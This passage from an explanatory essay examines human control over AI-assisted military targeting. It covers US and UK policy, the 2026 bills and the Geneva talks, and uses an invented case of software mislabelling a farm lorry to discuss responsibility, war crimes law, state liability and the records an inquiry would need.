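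"Appropriate" has no clear definition, so commanders can apply one rule to both a missile-defence system that must react in seconds and a drone that can circle for hours. But the vagueness also makes violations hard to prove. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told Congress that the Pentagon could also rewrite the directive at any time without a vote. The group wants a law requiring a person to approve each target, with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment.

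On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, one of the memorandum's aims is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary against changes that would shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline fell on 3 September, but press coverage of a congressional hearing two weeks later still cited the 2023 version.

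The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and for redesigning military work around what AI can do. In the same month, the Pentagon moved to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. This makes the content of the law more important, because suppliers could no longer set stricter limits by contract.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate Armed Services Committee draft that would set firmer rules and spell out parts of "human judgment". Systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, give operators adequate data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses. Those records would supply much of the evidence that is missing for the strikes in Somalia and Iraq.

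A separate House bill, H.R. 9729, would make the Pentagon identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force that involves AI. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill would ensure that people make the final decision on lethal force. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) quotes looser wording, "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", which, read literally, would allow oversight without approval.

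British policy uses a similarly flexible phrase. In its 2022 policy on AI, the Ministry of Defence rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This may mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, sets requirements for AI throughout British defence, including software that is not part of a weapon. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) still sees risks to human control in Britain's plans and criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm, which it would need to do to tell whether its rules work.

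### Why advisory software may fall outside

Rules on autonomous weapons usually apply when a machine both selects a target and attacks it. The US directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, including those that identify possible targets and draw an operator's attention to them, as long as the operator chooses which to attack. A drone with onboard recognition software that advises its operator could therefore fall under the directive.

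Software on a headquarters computer is harder to classify. It may find a vehicle and recommend an attack, but an officer approves the target and an artillery battery fires. No single part of this chain meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. Yet if the officer approves every recommendation within seconds, the result may be much the same as if a machine had selected the targets itself.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the whole chain of software as a weapon system, including the parts that combine sensor data and select targets. But a definition this broad could require weapons testing for maps, databases and message systems. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more limited update.

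The duties of distinction and precaution under the law of armed conflict apply to every attack, whatever tools staff used. However, advisory software may fall outside the extra safeguards, such as senior review and mandatory testing, which would reveal a problem before an attack.

### Whether an approval button proves control

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, listed decision-support systems among the subjects. Two of the five witnesses came from the campaign groups Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, and the other three from research institutions.

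Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (quoted in Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software's recommendation. Someone supervising several systems at once may also notice an error too late to prevent harm.

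An approval is useful evidence about a target only if the person would probably have refused a bad one. The rule for updating odds, used earlier for the van at Barisha, makes this exact:

odds of a valid target after approval = odds before × P(approve | valid) / P(approve | invalid).

If only working enemy tanks count as valid targets, 92 of the 100 vehicles reported as "T-72, 92%" are valid and 8 are not. When an officer approves 99% of the valid targets and 97% of the invalid ones, 92.1% of the approved targets are valid, barely more than before the review. When an officer approves 95% of the valid targets and 20% of the invalid ones, the figure is 98.2%. Both officers press the same button to approve a target, and a log of approvals would not show the difference between them unless someone later established which targets were invalid.

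The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* that well-designed, tested and properly used military AI systems could improve compliance with the law. A person who sees only one grainy image has little with which to verify a target. Software can bring up earlier images of the site, a second sensor's view and reports of civilians nearby. It can also check every vehicle for signs that a tired analyst would miss, and warn the officer to wait.

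Better tools may raise the legal standard. A commander may be unable to check a site against recent images during a battle if the check takes a week. Software that does it in a minute makes the check feasible and skipping it harder to justify. An army that had reliable recognition software and refused to use it could then be failing in its duty to verify targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for urgent policy attention but accepts that there is a serious case for autonomy in military systems. It also warns that these systems' behaviour is not reliably predictable outside the conditions of their training.

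Critics reply that armed forces buy the software to work faster, and that speed removes the conditions people need to exercise judgment. An article in Just Security points out that the opacity of many AI systems makes unreliable outputs hard to notice, especially at greater speed and scale. Automation bias and loss of skill may also weaken people's judgment. Someone is then still legally responsible for verification, but may have contributed almost nothing to it. A passage reprinted in Lawyers, Guns &amp; Money's *Minab revisited* (2026) states that legal responsibility for verification "cannot be delegated to an algorithm", but an officer who approves whatever the algorithm recommends has delegated it in practice.

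Both arguments can be right about the same software, because a commander decides how to use the time it saves. Drew Cukor recalled that staff before Maven spent 97% of their time gathering data. At that rate, a team handling 20 targets in a ten-hour day, or 30 minutes each, would have less than a minute to analyse each one. Software that cut the gathering to three minutes per target would let the team spend 27 minutes on each analysis, or keep the analysis under a minute and handle about 154 targets a day. Neither the US directive nor British policy sets a minimum time for checking, and a fixed minimum would be hard to defend when troops are under fire. A commander could more easily limit the number of targets per reviewer for planned attacks, where there is time to enforce the limit.

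### The decision in Geneva

International talks have focused on weapons that attack without further human action. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026, the members agreed to start developing rules on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international instrument.

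The members will wait until the drafting ends to decide whether that instrument will be legally binding. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons.

Most of the participating governments thought the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol, and the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the seven had asked for a draft by 2027. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the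 compromise a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty and repeated its call for "meaningful human control".

The dispute over existing law is partly about what new rules would add. Russia is right that the duties of distinction and precautions already apply to autonomous weapons, but those duties do not specify how long a person must have to check a target, what information the person must see or how a state must test its software. A new instrument could set such requirements, though the consensus rule lets any member block them.

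Even a binding instrument might not cover a system such as Maven Smart System. UN guidance defines autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, and an officer's approval is a human intervention. Governments discuss other military uses of AI in a separate UN process, which held informal exchanges in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), prepared for that meeting, states that armed forces already use AI in decisions such as choosing targets and weighing expected harm to civilians.

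## Responsibility after a mistaken identification

Suppose that a farm lorry is carrying irrigation pipes along a road near a front line. Recognition software on a drone labels it "rocket launcher" with a confidence score of 0.91. An operator approves the target after 40 seconds, and the missile kills the driver and a passenger. An inquiry into this invented case finds out what each party knew and could have done:

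| Party | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Only 40 of its 20,000 images showed lorries with long loads | Told the developer about the shortage |
| Developer | In an internal test, the network labelled 6 of 50 loaded lorries as launchers | Passed on this result, or trained the network on more such lorries |
| Tester | The software labelled 1 of 200 civilian lorries as a launcher, but all 200 were empty | Tested loaded lorries too |
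| Commander | The tester's result, and that farmers were moving pipes that month | Asked which lorries the test included, or allowed more than a minute per target |
| Operator | The label, the score and one still image | Opened the video, or asked for a view from another side |

Nobody knew both that the software confused loaded lorries with launchers and that this lorry was about to become a target. The error rate also looked lower by the time it reached the commander. If 500 loaded lorries use the road in a month, the software would be expected to mislabel two or three as launchers at the tester's rate of 0.5%, but 60 at the developer's rate of 12%.

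### The responsibility gap

The philosophers Andreas Matthias (2004) and Robert Sparrow (2007) argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. In their view, people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. Engineers do not write a learning system's rules and cannot always predict what it will do. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon does not choose its individual targets. Blaming the machine makes no sense either, because it cannot understand blame or suffer punishment. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, since a just war requires someone to answer for each death.

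The argument concerns weapons that select their own targets, so it applies only partly to the lorry, which an operator approved as a target. Still, nobody could have predicted that this lorry would be mislabelled.

One reply is that responsibility does not require such an exact prediction. A commander who shells a town cannot name the victims in advance but knows there will be some. Likewise, anyone who knew the 12% error rate could foresee about 60 false labels a month. If operators approve one in 20 of them, three lorries a month will come under attack. A commander who knows this has control over those attacks, because they can restrict the software, add checks or leave it switched off. The reply is weaker if nobody has measured the error rate, though someone still chose to field untested software. It fails for errors that no reasonable test would have found.

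Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by pointing to the chain of command, which already divides responsibility among many people. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) concludes instead that no one can definitively be held responsible when developers, operators and the machine all contribute. The two disagree about whether partial shares of responsibility are enough. In the lorry case they seem enough for moral criticism, at least of the developer, who kept quiet about a bad test result. They may not be enough for punishment, because each omission was small and would have been harmless if someone else had caught the error. Commanders also have little incentive to trace a fault to decisions that they or their superiors made.

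Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing agrees in advance to be responsible for whatever an autonomous system does, even without any other causal link to the harm. This would guarantee that someone answers for a misidentified lorry, and a general who had signed such a promise might ask harder questions about how the system was tested. But a court could not convict the general of a crime based on the promise alone, and investigators might stop looking for the causes of the error once they had someone to hold responsible.

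### Why war crimes law fits honest mistakes badly

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. The accused must normally have acted with intent and knowledge, and a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked either. The operator intended to destroy a rocket launcher and so did not commit this crime.

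Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully" instead. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that the term includes recklessness but not mere negligence. An operator who noticed the pipes and fired anyway might be reckless. A commander who knew about the 12% and still gave operators a minute per target might be too. But the commander here had seen only the reassuring figure. Criminal courts judge each person's state of mind separately, so they cannot combine the developer's knowledge with the operator's decision to establish one person's guilt.

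Command responsibility does not settle who is responsible for a mistaken identification, although philosophers often suggest that it does. In law, a commander is liable for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. If the operator made an honest mistake, there is no such crime. The developer's engineers are also not usually the commander's subordinates.

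IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* describes another doctrine, innocent agency, which the legal scholar Neha Jain has applied to robots. It covers people who commit a crime through someone who is not to blame, such as a small child. It would fit a commander who deliberately used faulty software to kill civilians, but nobody in the lorry case wanted that.

Military law also has lesser offences, such as dereliction of duty, which in the United States can be committed through neglect, but armed forces often prefer administrative penalties. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people after its crew mistook the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, and it said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional.

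### What the state owes

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do and must pay compensation if they break the laws of war. This rule is in Article 91 of Additional Protocol I and in the Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States. An injured party does not have to identify a guilty individual. The supplier, tester, commander and operator may each have made an excusable mistake, but the army may still have failed to take feasible precautions if it never tested its software on loaded lorries.

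If an army tested the software properly and made every feasible check, it might have broken no rule, and the families of civilians killed after a mistaken identification would then have no claim. Some writers therefore want the state that fields such a system to pay for any wrong label that leads to a death, even if it broke no rule. Many countries already apply this kind of strict liability to dangerous activities in peacetime. Extending it to these systems would give armies a financial reason to find errors early, although the sums may be too small to affect a large military budget.

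Enforcement is also difficult. US law bars claims against the government that arise from combat activities in wartime, so the victims' own government usually has to take up the case. In July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million, without accepting legal liability.

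The United States can also make voluntary payments to people harmed by its operations. The Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) describes these as expressions of sympathy, not as admissions of wrongdoing or compensation for the loss. The department acknowledged three strikes in 2025 that harmed civilians but decided, without explaining why, that payments were not appropriate for any of them.

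### When the operator takes the blame

The operator is the easiest person to blame for the strike on the lorry, because the operator's name is beside the approval in the log. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator similarly absorbs the blame, protecting the rest of the system.

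The operator did not choose the training images, the one-minute limit or the layout of the screen. The experiments with recognition aids showed that people often follow wrong advice, especially if they have no good way to check it. But the operator may still be at fault. If the video was one click away and the training required operators to watch it, approving the target without watching was careless, and excusing every such approval would give operators less reason to look.

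Investigators could test the two explanations by showing the same screen to 20 other trained operators, mixed in with ordinary cases and under the same time limit. If 17 of them also approved the lorry as a target, replacing the original operator would do little to prevent another mistaken strike. If only two did, the individual's conduct would matter much more. This test is possible only if someone has kept the image and a record of the screen.

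### What an inquiry needs

Each of the following records would answer a different question about the lorry:

- **The original image and video.** If a person can make out the pipes, a closer look would have prevented the strike. If the lorry covers only 15 pixels, the operator had no chance of recognising it, and the commander should have required another view.
- **The software version.** Investigators need the network itself, with its weights, to run the image again. A version number is of little use if the developer has since overwritten the file.
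- **All the scores.** The network gave "cargo lorry" 0.07, the second-highest score, but the screen showed only "rocket launcher, 0.91".
- **What the screen showed and what the operator opened.** In Airwars' fictional kill chain, the system logs the evidence behind a person's risk score, but the operator has only three minutes and skips part of it. A log of the available evidence would make that review look thorough.
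- **The time taken.** Forty seconds means one thing if the operator had an hour and another if ten more targets were waiting.
- **The alternatives.** The inquiry should establish whether a second drone was nearby, whether anyone suggested waiting, and how often this operator rejected the software's recommendations.

In the *Vincennes* case, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's recorded data showed that it was climbing. From the recording, investigators could tell that the combat system had tracked the airliner correctly and that people had misread or misreported the data. Without it, the crew's account might have led investigators to suspect the system.

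Storage is hardly an obstacle to keeping video records of strikes. A minute of drone video at four megabits per second takes up 30 megabytes, so one-minute clips of 1,000 strikes would fit on a phone. Armed forces have more reason to worry that the records could reveal what their sensors can detect, but investigators with security clearance could still use them.

The clearest published requirement is a US instruction from December 2023. According to the Department of War, it requires the department to archive accurate data on its operations "to the greatest extent practicable", assess reports of civilian harm, document the causes and keep the results. Assessors must not have been directly involved in the event. The department's description does not mention confidence scores, software versions or what operators saw. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles require auditable data sources and design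 documents, which should cover the supplier's images and the developer's tests but not the operator's 40 seconds. NATO adopted a similar principle of traceability in 2021. None of these documents fully lists the records to keep for each AI-assisted strike, and little is public about what other armed forces keep.

### Disclosure and harm records in 2025 and 2026

US officials have begun to speak more openly about AI in targeting, but mostly about whole campaigns. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the head of Central Command confirmed the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" against Iran. In June 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief gave a sworn statement in a lawsuit involving Elon Musk's company xAI. He said a version of its chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven Smart System during attacks on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The lorry driver's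 family could not learn from either statement whether software had chosen the target. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven's algorithms is still classified, according to Shabibi.

The US record of civilian harm has the same limitation. The published table gives each strike's date, place, type and number of casualties, but not its cause or whether AI played a part. The strike on the lorry would appear as an air strike with two killed and none injured. The Department of War counted 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in 2025, all in three air strikes on Yemen in April. For 2024 it had counted two killed and two injured, as Singh and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters. The department's text on the 2025 strike near Saada swaps the numbers of dead and injured. Only the table's figures for that strike, 68 killed and 47 injured, add up to the totals.

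The count is probably incomplete. Because the area was contested, the units involved did not visit the sites in Yemen or interview witnesses, and relied on intelligence, images and public reports. Zahn (2026) writes in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that dozens of victims from 2025 are still missing from the official account. Another 15 incidents in Yemen were under assessment in February 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants the strikes that hit a migrant detention centre in Saada and the port of Ras Isa to be investigated as possible war crimes.

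Investigators can use old records to correct a civilian casualty count years later. In 2025 Africa Command reassessed its April 2018 strike near El Buur, Somalia, after outside groups sent new information. It examined the original video with new methods, carried out more interviews and found a third civilian victim, a teenage boy. It had previously acknowledged only a woman and a child.

Britain may have no count of civilian harm to correct. Overton has criticised the Ministry of Defence for failing to record such harm, and for years the ministry acknowledged only one civilian death from its air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. If Britain had struck the lorry, there might have been no official record against which to check a family's complaint. In a separate article, *Britain's military AI revolution*, Overton (2026) also warns about secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance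 on private contractors.

The United States has meanwhile cut the staff who would help investigate. According to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), the centre went from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September. The department calls this a reduction of about two thirds, but its figures show a cut of about 78%. The department also stopped work on a shared database of civilian harm, which could have shown whether other units had mistaken loaded lorries for launchers. According to officials cited in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026), the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

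In an exercise, the centre's prototype AI assistant cut the time that staff needed to validate information about the civilian surroundings by 97%. The centre also developed a layer of civilian data for Maven Smart System, which might have warned the operator that farmers were using the road. These tools could do some of the lost staff's work before a strike. But the department gives no accuracy figure for the assistant, and faster validation of map data does not replace someone who interviews the driver's family after one.

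All the top commanders whom Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth polled in 2025 wanted to keep the civilian-protection programme intact, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026). By August 2026 the department was considering partly reversing the cuts.

### The position of contractors

The developer in the lorry case is a private company, and US law protects such companies well. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers that only the supplier knew of. The developer failed to report its own test result, so it might lose this protection.

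Families of people killed after a mistaken identification would probably lose a lawsuit over the deaths. After the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, relatives of some victims sued the United States and companies that had helped to build the ship's combat system. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both because the deaths resulted from combat. The greater risk to a company may therefore come from the Pentagon, which could cancel the contract or write future ones that require the developer to hand over test results for every vehicle type.

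Such a contract would help only if the results were honest and complete. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a House subcommittee draft that would give military staff, contractors and subcontractors a protected way to report problems with AI. An engineer who had seen the six mislabelled lorries could then have warned the Pentagon before the strike. The draft leaves unclear who would have to report, but it emphasises reporting without punishment. That approach is well suited to finding technical faults but can conflict with a family's wish to see someone held to account. Civil aviation handles this conflict by keeping safety investigations separate from legal proceedings.

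### What each remedy would have revealed

Most of the 2026 US proposals are in bills that had not become law by July, when the Arms Control Association called their path through Congress uncertain. The table compares some of the proposals with existing practice, assuming everyone carries them out properly.

| Remedy | What it would have revealed about the lorry | When |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with realistic civilian traffic | The 12% error rate, if the traffic included loaded lorries | Before the strike |
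| Protected reports by contractors' staff | The developer's internal test result | Before, if an engineer came forward |
| A check against a source that does not use AI | The pipes, if the source had a clear view | Before |
| A named commander for each attack | Who set the one-minute limit | After |
| A full record of the decision | The score of 0.07, the 40 seconds and the unopened video | After |
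| A shared register of AI failures | Whether other units had the same problem | After, but perhaps before the next strike |
| The current casualty report | The date, the place and two deaths | After |
| A voluntary payment | Nothing about the cause | After |

The test with civilian traffic and the named commander both come from Senator Adam Schiff's bill. Another bill, from Senator Elissa Slotkin, would let the Pentagon waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate is no higher than a trained operator's. Because the error rate is an average, software that is right about nearly every tank can meet this standard and still mistake one loaded lorry in eight for a launcher.

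The House bill on human oversight includes the check against a second source. Axios reports that it would apply to AI-generated targets for the first five years. The check's value depends on what counts as a second source. A camera that showed the lorry from the side would probably have revealed the pipes, but the operator's glance at the same still image would have added little.

Just Security points out that few of the Senate bills specifically require reports of civilian harm or of operators' over-reliance on software, and that the bills give little guidance on which records to keep. If the register in the Senate's draft defence bill covered only technical failures, it might include the wrong label but not the unopened video. Several separate bills would require records or audits, but no Senate bill provides for a review after a strike in which AI contributed to civilian harm.

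Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, criticises the lack of a US rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. In the lorry case, the commander could pause only the "rocket launcher" label on that road until the developer had run the image again, while the software continued to search for tanks. With 60 false labels and three mistaken strikes expected each month, a pause after the first mistaken strike would prevent the other two. It would also make real launchers harder to find. If launchers were firing on a town at the time, the commander might instead keep the label and require a second view of every vehicle that received it.
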